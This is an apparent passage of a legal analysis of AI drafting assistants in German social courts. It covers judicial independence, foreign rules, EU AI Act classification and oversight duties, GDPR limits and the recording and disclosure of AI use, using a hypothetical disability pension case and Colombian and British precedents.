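At their annual meeting in May 2025, the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts and the president of the Federal Court of Justice agreed to update a 2022 paper. A working group of 33 had written the 2022 version, while the new group had 55 participants from all the higher regional court districts. The 2022 version already contained a chapter on the constitutional limits of AI, but a shorter public copy leaves out most of it, so readers who want the constitutional reasoning need the full version.

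The paper is an influential professional opinion, but it isn't law. Its authors come almost entirely from the ordinary courts, and the list of participants includes one social court judge. The constitutional articles apply equally to social courts, but the paper's practical examples, such as flight delays and diesel cars, are harder to apply to them.

The working group draws its "red line" where AI moves from assisting the judge to prejudging the case. It names four areas beyond that line: assessing evidence, applying legal norms to the facts, exercising discretion or balancing interests, and making forecasts with direct legal consequences.

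All four are everyday work in a social court. A judge weighs evidence when deciding whether the clinic's report is more convincing than the insurer's doctor, and applies a norm when deciding whether a sick child was a good enough reason to miss a jobcentre appointment. In interim proceedings, the court has discretion over what exactly to order until the main case is decided. It must also forecast whether the applicant will win that case, and this forecast has immediate consequences for someone without money for food. Ms Keller's pension also requires a forecast, because such pensions are usually limited in time unless the recipient's health is unlikely to improve.

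The paper is inconsistent about which tasks it reserves for humans. In its conclusions, the group reserves balancing and discretionary decisions, and the reasons for them, for humans and limits language models to preparatory tasks at most. In the chapter on possible uses, however, it accepts that software could generate whole proposed decisions in mass cases. It also describes a stricter design, in which the judge outlines the legal reasoning and the software only puts it into words.

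This writing aid is compatible with the red line if "reasons" means the judge's thoughts and not every sentence that expresses them. Whole proposed decisions are harder to reconcile with the red line. They may be acceptable where judges have already settled the legal question and approved the text blocks, but the paragraph on Ms Keller's working capacity does not meet those conditions.

Parts of file review must also remain with the judge. The group counts preparing the file among the core responsibilities of those who decide, and points out that sorting facts into disputed and undisputed ones requires a first legal assessment. If software hides the clinic's report as a supposed duplicate, it removes evidence before anyone has weighed it. A court therefore cannot assume that a file-review assistant leaves the judge's work to the judge merely because it does not propose an outcome.

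### A draft written after the decision

After the three judges vote to grant Ms Keller's pension, the professional judge might ask the software to write the reasons. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht*, Rostalski and Janal describe Chinese pilot projects in which a platform can write all or part of a judgment after a human judge has decided the case. They consider AI compatible with judicial independence where it performs purely formal tasks. German case law does not appear to have settled whether writing reasons is such a task.

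The main argument against having a language model draft the reasons is that writing is part of deciding. A judge who tries to explain why the clinic's report outweighs the expert's doubts may find that it does not. In an urgent case, this can still change the result. A language model removes this test because it can write fluent reasons for granting or refusing the pension.

German procedural law also treats the reasons for a judgment as a record of the judges' thinking, not a justification that anyone could supply later. Since a 1993 ruling by the joint panel of Germany's highest federal courts, a judgment counts as having no reasons if the full text reaches the court office more than five months after the court announced the decision, because after so long the text may no longer reliably reflect what the judges discussed.

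The working group includes writing the decision in the protected core of judicial work, but it does not follow that a judge must compose every sentence alone. The protection exists chiefly to keep the administration from interfering with judges.

Judges have always had help. Trainee lawyers draft judgments as part of their training, research staff prepare opinions for federal judges, and whole courts share text blocks. The Social Courts Act allows a court to refer to the authority's own reasons instead of writing new ones, if it agrees with them and says so in the judgment. A court may therefore use words written by someone else, including one of the parties, as long as it adopts them as its own.

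The comparison with trainees has limits. A trainee can explain how they weighed the evidence, which a model cannot do reliably. A trainee also drafts only a few judgments a month, while a fault in a court's software can recur in thousands of them.

Having software draft a decision seems permissible if the judge has already settled the outcome, the decisive findings and the reasons for them. Entering only "grant the pension" would therefore not be enough. The judge must then check that the draft contains the reasons already settled and no others. The working group recommends a similar approach for criminal cases, where it would prefer software to word a decision that the court has already made and sketched. Its reason for this caution is the severity of criminal decisions. Losing one's only income is also severe, so the same caution would suit many social court cases.

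### Rules for judges in other countries

Italy has put a line much like the German one into statute. Article 15 of its 2025 AI law reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing a ruling. It does not mention drafts. A judge who has made all these decisions could probably let software write them down, but this is open to interpretation.

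A 2023 Spanish decree-law on digital justice allows the courts' systems to generate a full or partial draft, but only when the user asks for one. The user must be free to change all of it, and it becomes a decision only once the competent judge or official has approved it. The instruction that Spain's judicial council issued in January 2026 also requires judges to review such drafts personally, completely and critically. The condition that a draft appears only on request is worth copying, because a German social court judge who opens a file and finds a draft already there has lost the chance to form a view without it.

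Brazil comes closest to answering the question of when the judge must decide. The National Council of Justice's Resolution 615 of 2025 classifies software that helps to write judicial texts as low-risk if the judge supervises it, produces the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits of the case. Software that assesses evidence or draws conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts is high-risk. The same language model can therefore be low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether the judge has told it what to conclude.

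The guidance for judges in England and Wales isn't binding in the same way and is more cautious about legal reasoning. It says AI may be useful for summarising text but advises against using it for legal analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name, and the October 2025 version reminds them to read the underlying documents themselves. The guidance also covers tribunals, which hear most appeals over social benefits there.

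These rules all leave the decision with the judge. They differ mainly in how precisely they describe what the judge must do before and after the software writes a draft. Only Brazil's rules make the judge's instructions on the merits a condition of the lighter category. The rules are not evidence that judges follow the required steps.

### Reviewing the draft in Ms Keller's case

A review routine for a German social court has to combine legal duties with advice and common sense. In the table, "inference" marks steps that follow from the risks of drafting software but no German rule expressly requires.

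| Step | In Ms Keller's case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the key documents | The insurer's decisions, her submissions, her contribution record and all four medical assessments | Law: the court must consider the submissions and evidence. Inference: read these originals before any summary |
| Note a provisional view | Three to under six hours since January 2024, because the clinic observed her for five weeks | Guidance: in the working group's stricter design, the judge sketches the reasoning first |
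| Open the draft | After writing the note and, if lay judges take part, after the vote | Inference |
| Check each source | Open every linked page and read the surrounding text | Law: the judge must be personally convinced. Guidance: the software should link to the passages it used |
| Look for omitted evidence | Compare the draft with the full list of documents, including hidden duplicates | Law: duty to investigate and right to be heard. Inference: this method of checking |
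| Rewrite the weighing | Explain in the judge's own words why one assessment is more convincing | Law: the reasons must be those that guided the decision. Inference: rewriting them by hand |

The paragraph that grants Ms Keller's claim shows why the later steps are necessary even when the judge has given the software clear instructions. The draft's statement that the court's expert "did not rule out an earlier start" is accurate, but the expert could not say either way, and the wording sounds more favourable to Ms Keller than the report does. Checking only that the link opens the right page would not reveal this.

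The draft also omits the psychiatrist's letter on page 391. That letter supports the full pension she originally asked for, so the court must explain why it does not follow the psychiatrist. The judge's reason might be that the letter contains no test results and that the clinic found a greater capacity for work after observing her for weeks. The software could suggest this reason, but it belongs in the judgment only if the judge agrees with it.

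All this takes time. Suppose that writing the judgment unaided takes 240 minutes, reviewing a draft takes 110 and correcting it takes 40. These figures are invented, and they leave out the initial reading of the file, which is necessary either way. The draft then saves

240 − 110 − 40 = 90 minutes

If the draft turns out to be unusable, the judge has spent 110 minutes on the review and still has to write the judgment. With p as the share of unusable drafts, the average saving is

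90 × (1 − p) − 110 × p = 90 − 200p

The software therefore stops saving time if 45 percent of its drafts are unusable. The actual time lost on a bad draft would probably be smaller, because the judge knows the evidence better after the review.

A judge who spends only 20 minutes on the review would save 180 minutes instead of 90. This judge would look twice as successful in statistics on time saved, so a court that measures nothing else would reward the judges who check least.

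### Whether a ministry may require or forbid the tool

Germany's justice ministries use the average number of minutes each type of case takes to calculate how many judges a court needs. If a ministry lowered that average because a drafting assistant was available, judges who checked drafts thoroughly or did not use them would fall behind.

The working group regards this as indirect compulsion. In its view, a ministry may prescribe software for simple procedures, but it may not require judges to use software that supports the decision itself. It also may not use efficiency targets, staffing calculations or performance appraisals to pressure them into using it. The group's first demand is that courts not use AI to save on staff. Ministries with tight budgets may find this hard to accept, since saving time is one of the main reasons for buying the software.

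Judges can also feel pressure to follow the software if they must explain why they did not. Rostalski and Janal report that US judges who use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, have to give separate reasons if they depart from its recommendation. A similar rule for draft judgments in Germany would probably violate judicial independence, because agreeing with the software would always mean less work than disagreeing.

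A ban is harder to assess. The working group wants any rule that requires or prohibits using AI for the content of decisions to respect judicial independence. A ministry still does not have to buy every tool a judge would like, and it may block public chatbots, since a judge who pasted Ms Keller's psychiatric records into one could breach confidentiality and data protection rules. But if the ministry has already approved a secure drafting assistant, it would need good grounds to forbid judges from using it to word their own reasons. Failed tests would justify a ban, as would duties under the EU AI Act that the court cannot yet meet.

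The group calls for compulsory training, which would still leave judges free to decide whether to use the software. The training would also cover the risks of AI tools used by others. Even judges who never use the software will have to read statements of claim written by chatbots.

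## What EU law requires of the courts that run these systems

EU law governs the software and the bodies that develop and run it, while German law governs how judges treat a draft. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their purpose. It bans some systems and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk, which include some court tools. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people whose files the software processes.

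Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court tools because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry that launches an assistant in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half extra years to comply. It might lose that time if it replaced the underlying language model, which may well count as a significant change.

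### Which court tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect individual cases. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider, the body that develops a system or has it developed under its own name, decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

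No exemption applies to profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's health or performance at work. Software that estimates from four doctors' reports how many hours Ms Keller can work probably evaluates her, whereas software that copies the doctors' findings into a table does not.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed interpretation of these rules. Point 8(a) joins its two activities with "and", but the Commission considers it enough for a tool to assist with one of them. It also says that a system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Human involvement can help to show that a task is preparatory, but a promise that judges will review every draft does not take a drafting assistant out of the high-risk category. Under Brazil's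 rules, by contrast, the judge's role can move the same assistant into the low-risk category.

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed in July, and Secure Privacy (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026) expected a final version by the end of the year. Searches have not found one.

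Applied to five functions of a social court's software, the draft leads to roughly these results:

| Function | Probable result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymising judgments | Not high-risk | Adding a function that analyses the case |
| Sorting documents | Not high-risk | Ranking documents by usefulness, or hiding some |
| Summarising medical evidence | Disputed | A plain chronology is safer than a selection of key findings |
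| Calculating a benefit | Outside the Act if it uses only fixed rules | A language model that supplies the inputs |
| Drafting reasons | High-risk | Limiting the tool to polishing text the judge has written |

Software that only sorts documents can still fall outside the exemption. In an example about visa files, the Commission accepts software that puts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, provided it does not filter out or hide anything. The assistant that mistook the clinic's report on Ms Keller for a copy and hid it would not meet this condition. A court that wants to rely on the exemption should have the software mark suspected copies and leave them visible, which is also better for the claimant.

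Summaries are the hardest to classify. The Commission treats a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence and points to the relevant passages as outside point 8(a), because the tool only organises the material. But it regards a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text as likely to be high-risk. The good overview of Ms Keller's file has elements of both. Its table lists each doctor's findings, while the note below it about the contribution deadline applies a legal condition to her case. That note would probably make the tool high-risk. But a court with a duty to investigate needs that note most, so a ministry that removed it to avoid the high-risk category would make the assistant worse.

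According to the presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte (higher regional courts), calculators based purely on if-then rules are not AI systems under the Act. A program that works out basic income support from figures the judge enters would therefore fall outside the Act's definition. But if a language model takes the figures from the file and another component writes the reasons, the Commission would assess the whole combination. For repetitive cases, it likewise says software that only extracts facts and groups similar claims can be exempt as preparation, but becomes part of a high-risk system if it also suggests text for the decision based on earlier outcomes.

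The Commission clearly treats most drafting software as high-risk, including software that generates only part of a judgment or fills in templates for small claims. The classification is less certain when the software writes a draft after the judge has settled the outcome and the findings. A provider could argue that the software only improves the result of a completed human activity. But the Commission's example of such an improvement is proofreading a judgment that a judge has already written, and it wants the exemptions read narrowly. Ms Keller's judge had written only a short instruction, and the software added a claim about the court's expert that the instruction did not contain. It therefore seems better to classify that tool as high-risk too.

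By contrast, the Commission would exempt software that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts the draft does not address, as long as it does not suggest how to resolve them. Such software could have found the missing clinic report. A social court that wants help from AI without running a high-risk system could start with this kind of checker.

The distinction will matter for a language model project that Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia lead. *Training eines Sprachmodells in der Justiz* (Paal and Radtke, 2026) describes three planned uses of the model in civil cases: a table of disputed and undisputed facts, a timeline, and a draft of the judgment's statement of facts. On the Commission's reading, the timeline could stay outside the high-risk category if it stood alone. The draft probably could not, and including all three in one application would make the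 whole application high-risk.

### Who is the provider when a ministry commissions the software

The Act divides most duties between the provider and the deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority. If a court buys a finished product from a company, the company is the provider and the court, or the ministry responsible for it, is the deployer. But a ministry that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if a company writes all the code.

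StruKI would probably fit that description. Baden-Württemberg's ministry commissioned the feasibility studies, and in April 2025 it awarded IBM a framework contract for developing AI software, as it told Karrais and Weinmann. If StruKI goes into service as the ministry's system, the ministry must ensure that its contracts give it the test results and technical details it needs to comply. Another state that adopts StruKI unchanged would be a deployer. The justice ministries adopted a national AI strategy in April 2025 that should, among other things, give them a common understanding of these roles.

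A ministry can also become a provider unintentionally. If it sets up a general office assistant to draft judgments, it gives the system a new, high-risk purpose and takes over the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then share documentation and known limitations and give technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The ministry should check the licence for such an exclusion before judges use the tool.

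### What the provider and the deployer must do

A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For a drafting assistant, the most foreseeable misuse is a judge signing drafts without reading them. The data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, so good test results on flight-delay cases would not be enough for a system used in disability pension cases. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and tell users how accurate the system is and where it fails. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, so the provider must decide whether, for example, 90 percent recall on medical findings is enough. A supervisor or a court may later have to decide the same question.

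The AI Act does not require an outside body to test a court tool before it is used. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems may need independent testing, so the provider of a court tool certifies its own compliance. If the provider is a ministry, the state is certifying software for courts that mostly decide cases against public bodies. The Act allows this, but a ministry that wants claimants to trust the system would do well to publish its test results.

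The 2026 amendments make it easier to test for bias. Providers and deployers may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, including health data, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised files, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A court could therefore use real pension files for the test that changes only the claimant's name and sex, if it can first explain why synthetic files would not work.

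The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. If it suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. The provider and the deployer also have duties concerning logs, which matter mainly when the parties to a case dispute a ruling.

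A public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how oversight works, and what happens if something goes wrong. In a social court, the people at risk include claimants who write poor German or whose illness makes it hard for them to notice an omission. The amendments let the court refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap, but that assessment alone would not usually reveal that a tool overlooks handwritten letters.

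The training duty is the only one described here that already applies. It was relaxed in July 2026. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

### What Article 14 demands of oversight

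Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must build in the means for this or specify what the deployer must do.

In a court, the natural overseer is the judge who uses the draft. A button for rejecting the draft is not enough. The judge in Ms Keller's case could have pressed it at any time, but needed the list of hidden documents to notice the malfunction. The strongest reading of Article 14 of the AI Act for a social court is therefore that the software must show both the sources of its statements and what it left out. A provider could dispute this because the article does not expressly mention omissions.

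Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The experiments on anchoring suggest that people can follow a number even when they know it is meaningless, so a system may formally satisfy Article 14 while its users keep missing errors. The Act also does not require a second person to check the result, except for certain biometric identifications.

The deployer's duty to monitor the system can conflict with judicial independence. Counting how often each judge departs from the drafts would give a court president useful data on the software, but the president could also use the counts to put improper pressure on judges. Courts could instead monitor the software using practice files and error reports, or figures that do not identify individual judges.

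### Who may supervise a court's AI

Under Article 74(8), each member state must assign supervision of high-risk systems in the justice sector to its data protection authority or to another body that meets EU conditions for data protection supervisors in law enforcement. The supervisor must not affect the independence of the courts or interfere with their judicial activity.

Germany passed its law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), in July 2026. Heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reports that it made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, the central AI supervisor. An early draft placed the justice sector under an independent chamber within that agency. Critics of the draft objected that Article 74(8) of the AI Act reserves supervision of this sector for data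 protection authorities or bodies that member states have designated under the law enforcement directive. Supporters could answer that the article also allows another authority under the same conditions, and that a sufficiently independent chamber meets those conditions. The same objection would apply to the final law if it keeps the chamber.

The amendments make the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many AI systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model, but they exclude systems for the administration of justice. A national authority would therefore supervise a drafting assistant for courts even if a large AI company sold it and built it on its own model.

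Such an authority can respect judicial independence by examining the product instead of the rulings. It could inspect the documentation, test the software on invented case files and order the provider to correct a fault. It could not ask a judge why she followed the draft in a particular case, or tell her to decide it differently. Ordering a court to switch off a faulty assistant is a less clear case, because it changes how judges work but leaves every decision to them.

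### Health data, training and where the software runs

Nearly every social court file contains health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. A court can usually rely on its public task as the general legal basis for processing a file. The ban on processing health data has an exception for courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a judge does not need Ms Keller's consent to have software read her medical reports. The court still has to limit processing to what is necessary, so a program that only checks her contribution record should not be given her psychiatrist's letter.

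Training a model is harder to justify because the training does not decide anyone's case. Paal and Radtke, whose book is based on a legal opinion Paal prepared for Bavaria's justice ministry, first consider whether anonymisation has removed the link to a person. If it has not, they consider whether there is a general legal basis and, for sensitive data, an additional one. The Bavarian and North Rhine-Westphalian project uses mainly tenancy and traffic cases and excludes particularly sensitive ones, such as criminal, family and medical liability cases. The university teams in Munich and Cologne that train the model may use the data only on the ministries' instructions and not for their own research, which suggests that the ministries bear the main responsibility under data protection law.

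The project's anonymisation tool finds 94 to 96 percent of clearly identifying details such as names and addresses. For other kinds of information, including case numbers and the place of the court, the range is 68 to 96 percent. Results for extracts from case files may be lower, partly because of handwriting. If a judgment contains 20 names and addresses and the tool finds each with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is

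1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A name left in the text does not always identify someone, and a model may never reproduce it. But removing every name might not protect Ms Keller, because her neighbours may recognise a former warehouse packer of her age with a damaged back, depression and five weeks in a particular clinic. If the aim is to prevent this, it would make little sense to exclude medical liability cases but include social court files.

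The project's safeguards mean that the model is trained on little of the social courts' work. Retrieval-augmented generation can compensate for this by letting the software search statutes and published judgments and read the current file without being trained on it. A court that uses this method should have a contract that forbids the supplier from using the court's inputs to improve its own models.

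Where the software runs affects who can access the data. If it runs in the court system's own data centre, the state keeps control but has to pay for the hardware and staff. An outside company may process the files only under a contract and on the court's instructions, and the GDPR restricts transfers outside the EU. If the operator's parent company is American, US authorities may be able to demand data from it even if the server is in Frankfurt. Baden-Württemberg has specified a common interface between AI applications and the electronic files of all the German states. This makes it easier to change suppliers, but each state still has to decide where its files go.

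Under Article 55(3) of the GDPR, data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. In 2022 the Court of Justice interpreted "judicial capacity" broadly enough to include a Dutch court's practice of letting journalists read case documents. A judge's use of an assistant in a pending case would almost certainly be covered too. A ministry that trains a model or chooses a cloud provider is not acting as a court, so authorities can examine that work. The GDPR's preamble suggests that special bodies within the judiciary could supervise the data processing that authorities cannot.

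### Could a draft count as an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 makes it less certain that a judgment signed by a judge falls outside this rule.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring court in Wiesbaden, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also feared that a narrower reading would leave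 a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would not be able to.

The argument readily applies to a drafting assistant. Suppose judges give the software open instructions, as in the second version of Ms Keller's paragraph, and sign nearly all the drafts with few changes. The software has then produced an outcome automatically, the judges draw strongly on it, and the dismissal has legal effects. Describing the text as a draft would not change the legal analysis, any more than describing the score as information does.

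There are also good arguments against applying the judgment to courts. The judge has the whole file, while the bank saw little more than a number. The judge must also give reasons, and Ms Keller can appeal, so the gap in protection is smaller. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because judges may agree with good drafts after checking them carefully. The judgment also concerned a private company, so it can be applied to a court only by analogy.

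Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies probably depends on how judges use the draft. If the judge settles the outcome and the main findings before the software writes, the draft is not the decision, even if the judge changes little afterwards. If judges regularly take the outcome from the draft without examining the evidence, Article 22 could apply. The court would then need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects the people affected, with stricter conditions for health data. German law allows social authorities to issue some decisions fully automatically, but it has no such rule for judgments, and the constitution's requirement that judges decide would be an obstacle to introducing one.

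## What is recorded and what the parties are told

A signed ruling does not show whether the judge or the software chose the outcome. If Ms Keller loses, the judgment may contain the same sentences whether the judge decided on the reasons first or took them from the software's draft. To find out which happened, someone would need a record of how the judgment was written.

### Four questions to ChatGPT

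*Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), a ruling by Colombia's Corte Constitucional, depended on whether a judge had reached his decision before he consulted a chatbot. A single mother in Cartagena, whom the court calls Blanca, had asked her autistic son's health insurer to waive the fees for his therapies and pay for his travel to them. She sued, and in December 2022 a municipal judge ordered the insurer to do both. The insurer appealed.

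In January 2023 the appeal judge upheld the order because the insurer had not shown that the mother could afford the costs. He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments" for his decision, and included in the judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, along with its answers. He asked whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant such claims, whether the fees were a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. The answers supported the mother on all four points.

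The judge told the Constitutional Court that he had made the decision himself and used the chatbot only afterwards. In August 2024 the court accepted this because his judgment had set out the legal rules, a precedent and the solution before it introduced ChatGPT. The court let the ruling stand and extended the boy's free transport to all his medical appointments. The judge had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data, but the court found that he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility.

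The result seems right, since the first judge had reached it without AI. But the evidence for the sequence was weak, because paragraphs in a judgment need not appear in the order the judge wrote them, and the second question came close to asking ChatGPT for the outcome. A timestamped record would have been better evidence than the judge's own account.

The court's staff also repeated the questions in March 2024, from three accounts. They used the judge's wording in the first, added in the second that the user was a Colombian labour judge, and added in the third that the user was a law student. The appeal judge had received a confident yes to the question about fees, based on a 2015 law. The same question now produced the answer that exemptions vary from country to country. Repeating an instruction therefore cannot reliably recover an earlier draft, even if the model still has the same version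 number, so the court has to store the text when the software produces it.

### What the record would have to contain

A full record of the draft in Ms Keller's case would include:

| Item | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Whether a fault discovered later could have affected the draft |
| File overview, with the list of hidden documents | Whether the clinic's report was easy for the judge to find |
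| Every instruction, with its time | Whether the judge supplied the findings or left them open |
| Retrieved passages, and those ranked just below them | What evidence the model had, and what it narrowly missed |
| First draft | What the software proposed |
| The judge's changes, with their times | What the judge corrected |
| Signed text | What the court adopted |

The record has to include every prompt the judge enters. If it kept only the last one, a judge could ask the AI an open question, read the answer, and then enter that answer as a clear instruction, and the record would suggest that the judge had decided before consulting the AI. Even a complete log would not show whether the judge had also used a public chatbot on a private phone.

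The presidents of the higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) want a logging function in all AI tools used in courts, including those for which the AI Act does not require one. They add that courts must settle where to store the data, who has access and for how long. The Act's minimum retention period of six months would often be too short for an appeal, so a social court should keep the record at least until nobody can challenge the ruling any more.

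### One changed sentence

The draft that grants Ms Keller's claim contains this sentence:

> The court's expert found the same capacity in May 2025 and did not rule out an earlier start (page 1,131).

Suppose the judge changes it to:

> The court's expert found the same capacity in May 2025 but could not say whether it had already applied before the examination (page 1,131).

The comparison shows that the software wrote the first version and that the judge replaced it with wording closer to the expert's report and less favourable to Ms Keller. It suggests that the judge checked page 1,131, though a log of opened links would be better evidence.

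The comparison does not show why the judge made the change. The judge may have wanted to be fair to the pension insurer, or may have begun to doubt the result and then overcome the doubt. The three unchanged sentences are even harder to interpret, because the record looks the same whether the judge examined a sentence carefully and agreed with it or skipped it. The comparison also cannot reveal anchoring, because there is no version showing how the judge would have arranged the evidence without the draft.

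The percentage of words a judge changes can also be misleading. The judge replaced eight of the paragraph's 84 words, or about 10 percent. Deleting a single "not" could reverse a judgment, and a judge might rewrite the whole history of the proceedings without changing anything that matters. A low percentage across hundreds of rulings is a reason to look more closely, but it proves little about any single ruling.

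### Secrecy, independence and health data

The German Judges Act obliges professional and lay judges to keep silent about their deliberations and votes, even after they leave office. This lets them try out an argument, change their minds or lose a vote without outsiders learning of it. A log of what they type into the AI assistant could reveal a vote even if everyone kept silent. For example, an outvoted professional judge might type "the lay judges consider the clinic more convincing, I do not", which would record the vote on a server that the ministry may run.

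When a judge decides alone, as in most interim proceedings, there is no vote to keep secret. The Social Courts Act still excludes drafts of rulings, preparatory work and documents about votes from the parties' right to inspect the file. Parliament wrote this rule for judges' own notes. It probably also covers a language model's draft, but it is less obvious that it should cover a list of the documents that the software hid.

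People who want to rate judges could also use the logs. A court president could see how many minutes each judge spends on a draft and how many links they open, and a ministry could use the same figures to calculate staffing. The presidents of the higher regional courts recommend that the judiciary supervise its AI through its own bodies, because supervision by the executive conflicts with the separation of powers. This would keep the ministry out of supervision, but a committee of senior judges can also influence judges' careers.

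Parties could misuse the logs too. A pension insurer is the defendant in thousands of cases, and with access to enough records it could learn which phrases make the software retrieve a passage, then ask its doctors to use them. Ms Keller, who will probably sue only once, is unlikely to see enough records to do the same. Law firms might rank judges by how readily they accept drafts. France restricted this kind of analysis in 2019 by banning the use of judges' names from published rulings to evaluate or predict their professional behaviour.

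A full record is also a second collection of Ms Keller's health data, and the GDPR requires the court to keep no more than it needs. Storing page numbers instead of copied passages would reduce this duplication, since the pages are already in the file, but it would not record the text the model received. If text recognition missed the tick on the clinic's form, the judge could see the tick on the page, but it would be missing from the model's input. The court should keep the recognised text of the few passages the model used, store only references for the rest, and delete both when the time for challenges has passed.

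### Who may open the record

Keeping no record best protects deliberation. But without a record, a court that finds a fault in its software cannot tell which rulings the fault affected, and a judge who reached a decision before seeing the software's output cannot prove it.

A sealed record would solve both problems. A small panel of judges could open it for a specific reason, such as a known fault in a certain version. German administrative courts already have a similar procedure, in which a special panel reads an authority's secret files without showing them to the parties. But Ms Keller would have to give a reason for opening the record, and she might need to read the record to find one.

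An appeal court with access to the records could check them even if she suspected nothing. But the Higher Social Court examines the facts afresh, so it mainly needs to know which documents the first judge may have missed. The judge's instructions and deleted sentences would add little, and could draw the appeal judges into reviewing how a colleague thinks instead of whether the judgment is right.

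If the parties could read everything the court's software records, they would have the best chance of finding errors. But judges would then write their instructions knowing the parties would read them, or avoid the software and use a tool that leaves no record.

A divided record seems better than any of these options. The parties would receive the model's version and the complete list of documents, including the hidden ones. The appeal court could also see which passages the model received, but the parties should not routinely get them, because the search results partly reveal what the judge was looking for. The instructions, drafts and changes would stay sealed. Germany would probably need a new statutory rule, because the current exclusion of preparatory work does not distinguish between a judge's thoughts and a program's list.

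### A British judge's disclosure

Parties can ask about a judge's use of AI only if they know about it. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal judge told the parties that AI had been used. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in Britain.

In eleven appeals over about £15 million of capital gains tax, the taxpayers wanted documents from HMRC, the British tax authority. Judge Christopher McNall decided the request from the written submissions. He found HMRC's earlier search inadequate, partly because its list was missing eight documents from 2002 that the taxpayers had. He ordered a further search for tax returns, forms and correspondence, but refused access to HMRC's internal papers and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities.

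At the end he wrote that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an AI tool in the judiciary's secure system, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. He considered the case suitable because it was a separate procedural question with no hearing, no witness evidence and no need to assess anyone's honesty. He wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material." He noted that judges generally have no duty to describe their preparatory work, but said it seemed appropriate here.

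The taxpayers and HMRC learned this only from the decision, so they could not comment beforehand. That did little harm, because they had written most of what the tool summarised and could see whether the judge had missed an argument. A claimant in a social court is in a weaker position, because much of the file comes from the authority and from doctors, and she may never have read it.

McNall's statement would meet only part of the Colombian standard. The judicial council's guide to the ruling on Blanca's son (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024) requires judges to tell the parties that they used AI, why they needed it, why they are qualified to use it, how it works and what its limits are, what reasoning rests on it, and which data they used and where these appear in the decision. The council called the appeal judge's disclosure partial even though he had quoted every question and answer.

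If a social court repeated all this in thousands of judgments, it would become a standard paragraph that few people would read. The court could instead use its website to describe the judges' training, the system's limits and the reasons for buying the system. The letter to Ms Keller would then need only the facts about her own case.

### An accidental disclosure in Hesse

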